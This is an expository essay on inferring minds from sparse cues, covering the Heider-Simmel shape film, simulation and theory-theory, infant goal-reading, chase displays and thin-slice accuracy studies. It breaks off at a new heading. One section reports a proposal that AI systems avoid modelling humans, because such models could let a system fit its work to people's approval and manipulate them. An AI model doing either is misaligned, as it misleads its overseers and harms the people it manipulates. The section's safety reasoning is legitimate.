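# Reading Other Minds from Sparse Cues: Does It Take a Similar Mind?

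## What does it mean to read a mind from sparse cues?

People work out what others want, believe and feel largely by watching what they do. When an observer judges from behaviour that someone or something has a particular goal, belief or emotion, psychologists and philosophers call that judgement a mental-state attribution. Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the general ability to make these attributions and use them to explain and predict behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve leaving the house. If you know that he wants a banana, and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store, you can explain why he left, predict where he is heading and meet him there.

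An observer usually has only sparse cues, which are small in amount or stripped of detail, such as a silent ten-second clip or a dot moving across a screen. Psychologists often have strangers watch a thin slice, an excerpt of a person's behaviour shorter than five minutes, and then judge the person.

An early experiment removed the person altogether. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 36 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle, and asked what kind of person the big triangle was. Thirty-five of them chose words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". The instructions had told the students to treat the shapes as people, which explains why they described a person, but it is more surprising that nearly all of them described the same kind of person. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs without faces or voices,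 so the students had only movement to go on and must have supplied the rest themselves.

Their agreement does not show that they were right. Observers can agree with one another (consensus) without matching an independent record of the truth (accuracy), and Heider and Simmel said they were not testing correctness. A piece of cardboard has no motives, so there is no correct answer about what they are. Judgments about real people can be right or wrong, and a roomful of strangers can all mistake a shy man for an arrogant one.

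### Why a small cue can be enough

Heider and Simmel argued that nobody can infer a motive from movement alone, and they gave an example from outside their film. Two animals run in single file through high grass. If a dog is running behind a rabbit, the observer sees a chase, but if a small rabbit is running behind a big one, the observer sees leading and following. The motion could be identical in both cases, so the interpretation depends on what the observer already believes about dogs and rabbits.

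Statisticians call this kind of belief a prior: what an observer takes to be likely before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine the two:

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is how probable a goal is once the observer has seen the movement. On the right, the first factor is how well the goal would account for the movement, and the second is the prior. Two animals are about as likely to run in file when one is leading the other as when one is chasing the other. The first factor is therefore nearly the same for both explanations, and which one is more probable depends mostly on the prior.

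This is also why one observer can learn a lot from a clip and another almost nothing from the same clip. Suppose a man walks to his front door, pats his pockets and turns back. Someone familiar with human life may have four explanations in mind: he forgot his keys, he forgot his phone, he changed his plans, or somebody called him. Picking one out of four takes two bits of information, the equivalent of two well-chosen yes-or-no questions, and the pat on the pockets provides most of that. An observer with no idea what people are like might have to start from a million equally likely explanations. Picking one of those takes about twenty bits, which is more than the pat can provide.

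But if the true explanation is missing from a short list, or ranks very low on it, the observer reaches a wrong answer quickly and with confidence. The list also has to narrow the possibilities a great deal, because mindreading is what mathematicians call an inverse problem. The observer sees the effects (behaviour) and must recover the hidden causes (mental states), and many different causes would produce the same effects.

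### Four accounts of where the prior comes from

Simulation theorists answer that the observer's own mind supplies what the cues leave out. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to work out what she would do, and expects the opponent to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as "we just do the ticking for them". The philosopher Robert Gordon, one of the first to propose the view, contrasts this procedure with relying on implicit general knowledge.

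Theory-theorists hold that people read minds by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, 1997). One principle is that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, take that action. On this view, most of the knowledge is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Some theory-theorists think much of it is innate, while others think children build it by testing hypotheses, rather as scientists do.

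The rational-agent account requires much less. Observers assume that an agent pursues its goals efficiently and look for a goal that would make sense of the behaviour they see. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies this strategy to any system whose behaviour it successfully predicts, "whatever its innards".

Observers may also simply have learned what tends to follow what. A child who has often seen a raised fist come before a blow can flinch in time without any idea of anger. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theory-theory discusses, argues that similar processes, such as attentional cueing and statistical learning, may explain much of what looks like mindreading in infants. The same entry attributes any skill large language models have at mindreading tasks to regularities in the language people use about minds.

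Many philosophers now combine simulation with theory. Jane Heal, another founder of simulation theory, limits simulation to rational thinking. If you want sushi and believe that a certain restaurant delivers it, I can work out what you will do by imagining that I have the same desire and belief and deciding what to do. If you have taken a drug, I cannot work out its effects on you this way, so I need information about the drug.

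The rational-agent account is the easiest to turn into a calculation. Its computational form, called inverse planning, rates a candidate goal higher the more sensible the observed actions would be as a plan for achieving it. Real people are not perfectly efficient, so researchers separate what the agent wants (the reward function) from the procedure, flaws included, that turns those wants into actions (the planner). The same path past a café could be taken by a woman who doesn't want coffee or by one who wants it badly but hasn't noticed the café.

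### What counts as being built alike

Of the four accounts, simulation theory depends most openly on similarity between observer and observed. In 1987, Dennett objected that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge to predict what he will do when the wind blows, his answer is only as good as his knowledge of physics, and he asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Heal and Alvin Goldman, another leading simulation theorist, agreed that imagining being a radically different system requires a theory of it. But they replied that people are relevantly similar to one another, so a person simulating someone else only has to run in herself a process like the one the other person undergoes.

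The reply depends on the word "relevantly". Shared architecture can mean at least three kinds of similarity, and an observer may have one without the others.

Having a similar body means having similar limbs and muscles and a similar system for controlling them. Neuroscientists in Parma found cells in the premotor cortex of macaques that fire both when the monkey grasps an object and when it sees someone else grasp one. An observer without anything like a hand would presumably lack this overlap between grasping and seeing a grasp.

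Two minds are alike in their emotions if they can have the same feelings. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Wicker and colleagues, the left anterior insula responded preferentially both when people inhaled foul smells and when they watched videos of disgusted faces. This correlation does not show whether the viewers recognised the disgust by feeling a little of it themselves.

Likeness of general design is more abstract. It means that observer and observed both have goals and some picture of the world, and both use that picture to choose actions that serve their goals. A chess program and a grandmaster have this in common and little else. An AI system could therefore plan much as humans do without having hands or ever having felt disgust. This likeness might be enough for reading goals but not for reading feelings.

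The rational-agent account applies whatever the observed agent is made of, but even it requires an observer who can work out which action would have been efficient. It is not obvious whether calculating a plan on someone else's behalf makes the observer a planner in the relevant sense. If it does, every account that relies on rationality assumes that the observer and the agent are somewhat alike in general design, and the dispute is really about whether they also need similar bodies and emotions.

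### Two claims that are easy to run together

"We understand others because we are like them" contains a descriptive claim and a necessity claim. The descriptive claim is that humans use their own minds as a model for the person whose behaviour they are describing or predicting. Stich and Nichols, in *Folk Psychology*, attribute this view to Gordon and Goldman. The necessity claim is that nothing built differently could do as well from as little evidence.

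The descriptive claim could be true even if the necessity claim is false. Stich and Nichols are also the source of a standard analogy for this. To predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather, an engineer can calculate from aerodynamic theory or build a model and test it. If she used a model, we can't infer whether the calculation would have worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation describes an imaginary character who uses calculation, Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner. She forms a mental image of a banana without using her visual system, by reasoning from a detailed knowledge of how vision works. Philosophers invented her to sharpen the definition of simulation, but someone who holds the necessity claim has to explain why there could be no Rosanna for human wants and feelings, or why she would need far more evidence than we do.

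Brain recordings and people's characteristic mistakes can both help test the descriptive claim. If I use myself as the model, I should tend to err by assuming others are in the state I would be in. Testing the necessity claim requires observers who are not built like the people they observe.

In such tests, the words "from as little" can obscure how much each observer already knows. A person watching a ten-second clip draws on decades of life among people, and perhaps an inherited prior as well, while a language model draws on an enormous quantity of human writing. Strictly speaking, neither reads a mind from ten seconds of evidence. A fair comparison must use the same clip for both and also account for what each observer had to learn beforehand, and whether similarity to the person in the clip made that learning easier or unnecessary.

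### Predicting what someone will do and saying what they feel

An observer can predict behaviour without attributing mental states. If my neighbour crosses the street whenever he sees a certain man, I can predict that he will do it again without knowing whether he fears the man, dislikes him or owes him money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theory-theory, mindreading requires much more than prediction. The mindreader represents attitudes such as belief and desire, along with what they are about, and understands how they relate to one another.

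Dennett's approach deliberately ignores the difference. As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally, whether or not it "really" has beliefs. That approach is reasonable for beating a chess computer but less helpful for finding out whether a friend is hurt.

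Goals fall in between, because a goal can mean a state of affairs that behaviour tends towards or something that somebody wants. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle reach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. When the rectangle was removed, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it took the shorter, straight path, which they had not seen before. Longer looking is the usual sign that an infant did not expect something. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that one-year-olds form such expectations without any notion of mental states. On their account, the child assumes that an action will reach its end state efficiently given the obstacles, and only later takes beliefs and desires into account.

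More recent, provisional evidence fits that picture. In a 2025 study, still unpublished as of the last revision of the encyclopedia's entry on theory-theory, Schuwerk and colleagues tested 521 toddlers and 703 adults in many laboratories. The toddlers looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it, but only the adults also adjusted their expectations to whether the agent knew the relevant fact. So an observer may be good at reading goals and poor at reading beliefs, and there is no reason to assume that skill at either brings skill at reading emotions.

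### Why AI researchers ask the question

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed more work on advanced AI systems that do without "human models", meaning models of human values or of the thinking and behaviour that express them. One reason is that human models make a system's work harder to audit. If a system that has learned what people approve of designs a city's transit network, our liking the design is weaker evidence that it is good, because the system may have fitted it to our approval. Another reason is that a bug could make a system pursue the opposite of its objective, which does less harm if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns human preferences. They also worry about manipulation, which is much easier with a good psychological model of the people being manipulated, though predicting their reactions might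 be enough. One of their suggestions is to train AI in computer-generated virtual worlds, where it is less likely to form human models than if it is trained on human text and video. But they admit that even seemingly independent tasks leak a little information about the people who set them. A transit network is for passengers, and a collection of puzzles reflects the interests of whoever wrote it. These leaks are sparse cues, and the proposal makes a system safer only if the system cannot easily infer the rest of human psychology from them. A system without a human-like body or human-like emotions may stay ignorant of us for a long time if the inference requires them, but keeping people out of the training data gains very little if a capable planner can make the inference from the puzzles.

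## What do people see in moving shapes?

Heider and Simmel's film, about two and a half minutes long, is hard to describe without treating the shapes as people. The rectangle has a flap that opens like a door, and the big triangle goes inside. The small triangle and the disc arrive, the big triangle comes out and beats the small one, and the disc slips indoors. The big triangle follows and chases the disc from corner to corner until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The pair shut the big triangle in, but it escapes, chases them twice round the rectangle, loses them and smashes the walls. Even Heider and Simmel avoided a purely geometrical description, because they thought it would be too hard to follow.

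They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women and gave each group a different task. The 34 students in the first group only had to write down what happened. Their answers are the best evidence that people see characters unprompted, because nobody had suggested any to them. Thirty-three described living beings, nearly always people, though two described birds, and 19 told a connected story. The other student described the film in geometric terms, with "a large solid triangle" entering a rectangle, but near the end she too called the triangle "he".

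The 36 students in the second group, who were told to treat the shapes as people, agreed closely on what happened. Thirty-three thought the disc went into the house to hide or shelter from the fight, and 34 thought the big triangle broke the walls out of frustration at the pair's escape. They agreed less about the reasons for the fight. Half described some version of two men fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the big triangle's bullying nature, and one saw an angry mother punishing two children who had come home late. Nothing on the screen marks the disc as female, yet 22 students called it a girl, a woman or feminine, so the romance probably came from stories they already knew.

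The third group, of 44, watched the film backwards, which kept every shape and position and changed only the order. All but two still saw people in action, but they no longer agreed on the plot. One student described Man in a cell that stood for Fate, troubled by Woman and Evil. Another saw a condemned prisoner and his executioner, and a third saw parents quarrelling over a child. In the scene where the shapes circle the house, almost everyone who had watched the film forwards saw the big triangle chasing the other two. In the reversed film, the pair move behind the big triangle. Of the nine students who clearly said which side started the movement, four said the pair were chasing the big triangle and five said it was leading them. Those who saw a chase had taken the big triangle for a coward, a wrongdoer or a cautious type, while those who saw it leading had taken it for characters such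 as a bully or a businessman with a house to sell. Heider and Simmel found the answers too varied to count, so they gave no figure for how far agreement fell.

Heider and Simmel wanted to study the perception of people the way other researchers studied colour and movement, by asking which conditions produce which experience. Those researchers had largely stopped asking whether the experience was correct. Earlier work on facial expressions had asked how correctly people interpret them, and Heider and Simmel thought this left open what people go by when they interpret anything. A viewer of their film could still be right in a loose sense, because the film-makers had something in mind when they moved the cut-outs. Their own outline includes a fight that the big triangle wins, so a viewer who reports a fight agrees with them about the story, though no real fight took place.

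### Which movements look alive

When a shape opens the door, the two move together in contact, so the motion alone doesn't show which is moving the other. Viewers always thought the shape was moving the door, whether the film ran forwards or backwards. Heider and Simmel explained this by pointing out that the door never moves unless something is touching it, while the triangles and the disc move about on their own. They expected that if the door had moved about freely and the triangle had never moved alone, people would have seen the door pushing the triangle.

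In 2000, Tremoulet and Feldman tested the effect of independent movement by showing people a single dot on a blank background. One change of velocity was enough to make the dot look alive, and the impression grew stronger with larger changes of speed and direction. According to the 2023 review *When shapes are more than shapes*, an object that keeps moving steadily, or turns because something has hit it, typically does not look alive. The usual explanation is self-propulsion. An object that speeds up or swerves when nothing is touching it seems to have its own source of energy.

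The surroundings matter too. When experimenters placed a motionless rectangle so that the dot touched it at the moment of turning, viewers tended not to see the turn as intentional, even when the dot left at an angle that an ordinary bounce would not produce. Viewers evidently did not check the motion carefully against the laws of physics. Contact at the right moment seems to have been enough for them to attribute the turn to an outside cause.

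In 2009 Gao, Newman and Scholl programmed one disc, the "wolf", to pursue another, the "sheep", among discs that moved independently, and asked viewers to find the chase. They varied how directly the wolf headed for the sheep. People easily spotted a wolf that headed straight for the sheep, but they missed one that strayed far enough from the direct line, although it was still in pursuit. Because the program determined which disc was chasing which, the experimenters could measure how often viewers' impressions of intention were wrong.

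Gao and other colleagues later reported a "wolfpack effect". When randomly moving darts all keep pointing at the same disc, people get the impression that a pack is hunting it. The researchers took the direction a shape faces to be a new cue to animacy. They thought the cue worked automatically because it seemed irrelevant to the task they had set. A critical reply, *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect*, argues that a dart seems to shift slightly in the direction it points, and that across a crowd of darts these small shifts add up to apparent movement towards the disc. If so, people are responding to apparent pursuit rather than to facing direction itself. In some of the tasks they may only have been keeping their distance, which does not require attributing a wish to any dart.

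People's ratings of how alive a shape looks are also a poor guide to how well they can tell what it is doing. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings but not detection*, found that people rated a shape as more animate when the position of its eyes suggested which way it was facing, but the eyes did not help them detect chasing.

Some animals respond to similar patterns. *Perception of animate motion in dogs* (2025) covers experiments in which Abdai and colleagues showed dogs two displays side by side, one of shapes chasing each other and one of shapes moving independently. The dogs soon turned to the independent shapes, and human adults and five-month-old infants behaved similarly. One suggestion is that they recognised the chase quickly and then moved on to the other display, but where a dog looks is weak evidence for this. Kawabe mentions a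 simpler case, in which medaka fish show predatory behaviour towards certain irregular patterns of movement, presumably without any idea of what the moving thing wants.

### The animated triangles

Free descriptions of a single film are hard to compare. The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé made this easier in 2000 with the animated triangles, twelve silent films of 34 to 45 seconds, each showing a large red triangle and a small blue one. Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) describe the three kinds in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*. In four films, the triangles drift about or bounce off the walls without interacting. In another four, they do something together, such as dancing, chasing, fighting or leading. In the last four, the "theory of mind" films, one triangle responds to what the other seems to be thinking or feeling,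 so viewers get the impression of seduction, cheating, joking or surprise.

After each film the viewer describes what happened, and a scorer grades the description from 0 to 5, mainly by its verbs. "They bounced around" would get 0. A description gets 1 if a triangle acts with a purpose on its own, 2 if the two act together, and 3 if one acts in response to what the other does. Descriptions that involve mental states, such as one triangle trying to fool the other, get 4 or 5. Across the studies that Morales-Bader and colleagues compared, average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 for the random films, from 2.21 to 2.64 for the goal-directed films, and from 2.73 to 3.80 for the theory-of-mind films.

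The grade measures how much the viewer attributes mental states to the shapes, regardless of whether the description fits. Someone who writes that one triangle is mocking the other would score as high as someone who writes that it is coaxing the other, as the designers intended. Some researchers score fit separately, but they judge it by the designers' script.

Morales-Bader and colleagues also tested how much cues other than movement affect the grades. They showed some students stick figures that followed the same paths as the triangles, and introduced the triangles to others as people, Mr X and Mr Y. Introducing the triangles as people raised the grades for the random and goal-directed films but not for the theory-of-mind films. Stick figures drew higher grades than plain triangles when the movement was random, but lower grades in the theory-of-mind films. A human name or outline therefore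 seems to help people see intentions mostly when the movement offers few cues, and a human outline may even hinder them when the movement offers many.

Heider and Simmel's result may also have depended partly on their particular film, which many researchers were still using 75 years later. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a repeat with 32 new colour films of various social plots. The 66 viewers who wrote narratives about them again attributed social meaning to the shapes without prompting, though the number of attributions varied between viewers and between films. This variation is lost in a count like 33 out of 34, where someone who merely mentions two birds counts the same as someone who describes a full melodrama.

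People who watch moving shapes may also think of emotions such as fear or anger sooner than of beliefs. In *Social and Perceptual Attributions Derived from Moving Shapes*, Grossman, Torabian and colleagues (2024) had viewers describe 100 animations, first in single keywords and then by choosing from a list. They used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions of different films were, and compared the pattern with three models. The model based on emotion fitted best, followed by the one based on how the shapes interact and then the one based on mental-state attribution. The source is only a conference abstract, and the list must have influenced some of the answers.

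The largest sample comes from the Human Connectome Project, which maps brain connections and scanned 1,049 adults as they watched 20-second versions of ten of the Frith-Happé films. The project's researchers had labelled five of the films social and five not. Emily Finn of Dartmouth College and her colleagues compared these labels with the viewers' own judgements, as The Transmitter reported in *People's perceptions of 'social' animations don't always square with researchers' labels*. Nearly all the viewers agreed that triangles moving in straight lines like billiard balls were not social. They disagreed about a film of a fish-like shape and a circle with something like a fishing line, and some could not decide. Activity in brain areas linked with social behaviour matched the viewers' judgements more often than it matched the labels. People who reported more loneliness or anxiety were slightly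 more likely to call a film social.

These disagreements matter because researchers have treated the labels as the correct answers, especially when comparing autistic and non-autistic people. Finn asked, "who is to say what is correct or incorrect with these animations?"

### Infants and the efficient path

Adults have heard stories all their lives, so their answers to these films cannot show how little knowledge it takes to see a goal in a moving shape. Infants have had much less time to learn about people. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues reported the experiment with the jumping circle, in which twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump once the obstacle was gone.

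A control group of infants saw the same jumps with the rectangle out of the way, so jumping was never the efficient route. When they later saw the jump and the straight path with no rectangle, they looked at both for about equally long. This rules out the simplest explanations, such as jumps being more interesting to watch, because this group would then have looked longer at the jump too. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* reports similar evidence from nine-month-olds.

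*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) discusses a proposal that infants rely on motion cues to decide which things have goals, which would require them to see a shape as alive first. A 1999 experiment by Csibra, Gergely and others counts against this proposal. They removed the signs that a circle was moving under its own power, and nine-month-olds still expected it to take the efficient path. Infants may therefore consider both whether a thing moves like something alive and whether its path makes sense as a way of getting somewhere. The second can be computed without any notion of what it is like to be alive.

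### When somebody is steering

In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) had people control the shapes, so that viewers would have real intentions to recover. Two players in separate rooms in Berlin each used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. The experimenters told them to chase and flee, guard and invade, court, follow, fight or play, but not how to do it. A third person watched the arrowheads and guessed which of the six tasks it was, and every correct guess earned all three of them about 50 US cents. Ten trios produced 240 recordings, and the researchers kept the 24 that people had judged most accurately.

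Twelve other German adults watched 40 seconds of each recording and chose one of the six tasks. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They did best on chasing (88%) and courting (85%) and worst on playing (65%) and guarding (63%). When they misidentified a guarding clip, they usually called it playing, which is understandable because play uses moves from more serious activities.

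Some of the information was in simple features of the movement. Chasers averaged 740 pixels per second and followers 137, so a program with no concept of hunger or fear could separate most of the chases from the followings by speed alone, though someone would still have to tell it which group was called chasing.

The Berlin viewers might have succeeded because they and the Berlin players shared local ideas about what a chase or a fight looks like. To check this, Barrett tested 23 Shuar adults in a village in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shuar live by hunting and gardening, and the participants had virtually no experience with computers. They watched 20-second clips of dots chasing, following, fighting or playing and chose between two descriptions in their own language. They were right 79% of the time, and 40 German adults who took the same test were right 80% of the time. The two groups also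 made similar mistakes, most often choosing "playing" when it was wrong. Local conventions cannot easily explain these similarities.

The 80% looks better than the 75% in the first experiment but is actually a weaker result, because a coin toss gets one of two options right half the time. Suppose that a viewer recognises some of the clips and guesses at random on the rest. The share recognised is then

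(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which comes to about 70% for the choice among six and 60% for the choice between two. The clips in the easier-looking test were also half as long, and they showed round dots, which do not point anywhere as arrowheads do.

German children took the two-option test as well. Four-year-olds scored 64% and five-year-olds 63%, but three-year-olds scored at about chance. The three-year-olds' result is odd if infants can already see goals in moving shapes. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the younger children had trouble with the display or the words, and some children asked what *verfolgen*, the German word for chasing, meant. These children had to match a movement to a name, whereas an infant only has to be surprised by a pointless jump.

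The Germans and the Shuar agreed both with each other (consensus) and with the instructions the players had received (accuracy). But the accuracy scores come from the clearest tenth of the recordings, made by players who were paid for being easy to read. In an earlier version, the experimenters did not pay the players and gave them more explicit directions on how to move, and viewers were right only 49% of the time. The viewers also identified only the players' tasks. A player who steered an arrowhead as if courting was not in love with the other player, so the experiment could not test whether people can tell what someone feels from how they move.

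## How accurate are judgements from a few seconds of behaviour?

With film of real people, psychologists can also check judgements about feelings and character. They show strangers a short clip, or "thin slice", of a therapist, a teacher or someone telling a lie, then compare the strangers' judgements with evidence they never saw.

Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, combined 44 such studies into 38 independent results. Untrained judges watched or listened to the slices, or read transcripts of them. The outcomes included whether someone was lying, whether a patient was depressed and how highly a supervisor rated a therapist. Ambady and Rosenthal left out studies that checked judgements against people's descriptions of themselves, since those descriptions depend on how well people know themselves. All 38 correlations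 between judgement and outcome were positive, ranging from .10 to .87, with an average of .39 and a median of .30.

Most of these outcomes are lasting qualities or facts about a person's situation, rather than what the person wanted or felt at that moment. The average is therefore only indirect evidence about mindreading.

### What a correlation of .39 means

A correlation of 0 means the judgement doesn't help predict the outcome, and 1 means it predicts the outcome exactly. Squaring the correlation of .39 gives .15, so the judgements account for about 15% of the variance in the outcome, a measure of how much people differ on it.

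Suppose that 100 of 200 people are depressed and judges have to pick out those 100. At a correlation of .39, they would pick about 70 of the depressed people and wrongly pick about 30 of the others. They would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed without seeing a thin slice. Ambady and Rosenthal instead describe judges as being right nearly 70% of the time with a slice and about 30% without one, which makes the slice sound more useful than it is.

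Even that is generous when people differ by degrees instead of falling into two equal groups. If judgements and outcomes both follow bell curves, and the judge only has to say whether someone is above or below average, the share of correct answers is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. This comes to about 63% for .39 and 60% for the median of .30.

Longer and more expensive assessments did no better. The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, assessed its officers with tests, exercises and interviews, and these assessments correlated on average .26 with ratings of their work. At the Menninger School of Psychiatry, judges used interviews and psychological tests to predict how supervisors would rate trainees, and their predictions correlated .31 with the ratings.

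The average may be too high because of unpublished studies that found no effect. Ambady and Rosenthal calculated that it would take 7,110 such studies to make the overall effect statistically insignificant. This is good evidence that the true effect isn't zero, but much weaker evidence that it is as large as .39, because 38 more results averaging zero would halve it.

They also found no reliable gain from longer clips. Studies that showed under 30 seconds averaged .33 and those that showed four to five minutes averaged .45, but the difference was not statistically significant. The studies also differed in their people and outcomes, which could have hidden a benefit from extra time.

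### Thirteen teachers and half a minute

The best-known experiment, the main study in Ambady and Rosenthal's *Half a Minute* (1993), used even less footage. They took videos of 13 graduate students teaching university classes and cut three ten-second clips from each, from near the start, the middle and near the end. Nine female undergraduates watched the clips without sound and rated each teacher on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and enthusiasm, but not on how good the teaching was. Their combined ratings correlated .76 with the evaluations that the teachers' own students gave at the end of the term.

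Good looks did not explain the result. Two other judges rated the teachers' attractiveness from still pictures, and controlling for those ratings lowered the correlation only to .74. Fidgeting was a better clue, as teachers who fidgeted with their hands received much worse evaluations.

In a second study, of 13 high-school teachers, the outcome was the principal's rating, and the correlation was .68. The researchers then cut the clips to five and two seconds, still showing three per teacher. For the university teachers, the correlations were .44 with five-second clips and .71 with two-second clips. For the school teachers, they were .47 and .31.

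University teachers are probably not easier to judge from two seconds of behaviour than from five. With only 13 teachers, correlations vary a lot by chance. The 95% confidence interval around .76 runs from about .36 to .92, and the interval around .31 includes zero. The researchers concluded that judgements from the shorter clips were not significantly less accurate, but with such small samples they could have detected only a very large difference.

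The high correlations also come from averaging the ratings of several judges, which cancels out individual quirks. Ambady and Rosenthal put the reliability of the nine judges' combined rating at .85 and that of a single judge's rating at .36. From these figures, we would expect a typical judge alone to reach a correlation of about .50 (.76 × √(.36/.85)). In ordinary life a first impression comes from one person, and the researchers advised using the combined judgements of several people.

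### What served as the truth

Students' evaluations are also impressions, though students know their teacher far better than a stranger who has watched a silent half-minute clip. If students like teachers who look confident and keep their hands still, the strangers may have predicted how much students would like a teacher, not how well he taught. Ambady and Rosenthal cited research connecting evaluations with how much students learn, and recommended that future studies measure learning directly. The principal's rating is an even weaker measure of teaching, since it was one person's opinion and every teacher received a 4 or a 5 out of 5.

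In the 1992 collection, the 16 results on lying have the clearest record of the truth, because the experimenters had told people when to lie. These results averaged .31, compared with .41 for clinical outcomes and .47 for social ones, which included ratings of teachers. The differences were not statistically significant, but they are in the direction one would expect if some of the higher figures came from one set of impressions agreeing with another. According to a critic whom Ambady and Rosenthal quote, people trying to detect lies are rarely right more than 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

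### The same people in shorter and longer clips

Carney, Colvin and Hall (2007), in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, compared clips of different lengths showing the same people. They filmed pairs of students, each a man and a woman, getting to know each other for five minutes, and selected 30 of the students for strangers to judge. Each of 334 judges watched ten students, with sound, for 5, 20, 45, 60 or 300 seconds.

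The researchers measured the students' personalities by averaging questionnaires filled in by the student, friends and parents, and their intelligence with a 12-minute test. They then calculated each judge's accuracy by correlating that judge's ratings of the ten students with the students' scores. This is closer to ordinary life than averaging nine judges' ratings first, and it gives lower correlations.

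| What judges rated | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .52 | .55 |
| Negative emotion | .31 | .33 | .28 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .34 | .39 |
| Intelligence | .24 | .24 | .21 |
| Neuroticism | .14 | .22 | .29 |
| Positive emotion | .06 | .20 | .26 |
| Openness | .10 | .16 | .21 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .17 | .21 |
| Average of all eight | .17 | .28 | .31 |

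Longer clips improved accuracy on average, though most of the gain came within the first minute. The benefit was greatest for extraversion, which was also the easiest trait to judge, presumably because outgoing people talk a lot and are visibly outgoing. Agreeableness was the hardest to judge. After five seconds, judges were no better than chance at telling which students were kind and trusting, and after five minutes their accuracy was only .21. Extra time made no difference to judgements of intelligence and negative emotion.

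Carney and colleagues point out that a result can be better than chance and still be small. A correlation of .17 was statistically significant, but by the bell-curve formula it means getting about 55% of above-or-below-average judgements right. Readers told only that strangers are "accurate" after five seconds may expect a much higher figure.

Accuracy also depended on which part of the conversation judges saw, sometimes more than on how long they watched. For extraversion, accuracy was .02 when they saw five seconds from the first minute and .42 when they saw five seconds from the third. Carney and colleagues suggest that people are too nervous at the start to behave like themselves.

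A minute of behaviour may be nearly as informative as five because some behaviour stays fairly steady through a conversation. *Reliability and validity of nonverbal thin slices in social interactions* (Murphy et al., 2015) measured how much people gazed at their partner, nodded, smiled, gestured, touched themselves and spoke, without asking anyone to judge them. It compared slices of 30 or 60 seconds with the rest of the conversation, across various settings including job interviews. People who looked at their partner a lot in one slice usually did so in the others, with a typical correlation of about .60 between slices. The correlation was about .25 for speaking time, which depends on how much the other person talks.

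If each slice is a noisy measurement of a stable habit, the reliability of n slices together is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between single slices. Three slices of gaze are enough for a reliability of .80, but speaking time needs twelve. Once the slices on hand have measured a habit well, more footage of the same conversation adds almost nothing. This may explain why accuracy levels off so early, and why it does so at a low level: an accurate measurement of how much someone nods is still only a weak clue to whether he is kind.

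Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, warn that a good sample of behaviour is not necessarily a good guide to the person. They separate three questions: whether a slice represents the whole recording, whether it predicts something else about the person, and whether judges become more accurate with longer slices.

Photographs contain less information than video, and the evidence on judging personality from them is mixed. *Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions* reviews studies in which judges rated strangers' personalities from pictures, and reports inconsistent findings for openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. In one 2009 experiment, extraversion was the only trait for which the judges' ratings matched the strangers' descriptions of themselves. The judges were also most confident about extraversion, so they may have had some idea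 of when their judgements were accurate.

### Guessing what someone is thinking

Unlike a trait, which stays much the same for years, a thought may last a few seconds. The psychologist William Ickes studies how well people can work out the specific content of other people's thoughts, an ability he calls empathic accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* explains that he defines this ability by its results, which leaves open whether people succeed by simulation, by theory or in some other way.

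In his method, two people have a conversation on camera. Afterwards each watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Someone else then watches the recording, which pauses at those moments, and writes down a guess at each thought or feeling. Independent raters give each guess two points if it is essentially the same as the original, one if it is similar and none if it is essentially different.

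Ickes has put the average score for guessing another person's thoughts at around 20% of the available points for strangers and around 30% for close friends. With ten thoughts to guess, a stranger's 20% means getting two right, or four partly right. Some of those points are bound to come from guesses that would suit almost any first conversation, such as "she's wondering what to say next", so the score overstates how well the stranger read this particular person.

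Comparing friends with strangers gives some evidence on whether a reader needs to be like the person being read. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 experiment by Stinson and Ickes in which male friends guessed each other's thoughts better than male strangers did. Similar dispositions did not explain the advantage, so the friends seem to have gained from what they knew about each other. However, all the participants were young men, and even the strangers were much more alike than a human and an octopus.

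These experiments measure accuracy against what people wrote about their own thoughts. They may have forgotten a thought, tidied it up or left out something embarrassing about the person sitting opposite. But these reports are the only record in the thin-slice literature that comes from the person who had the thought.

### Whether faces show feelings
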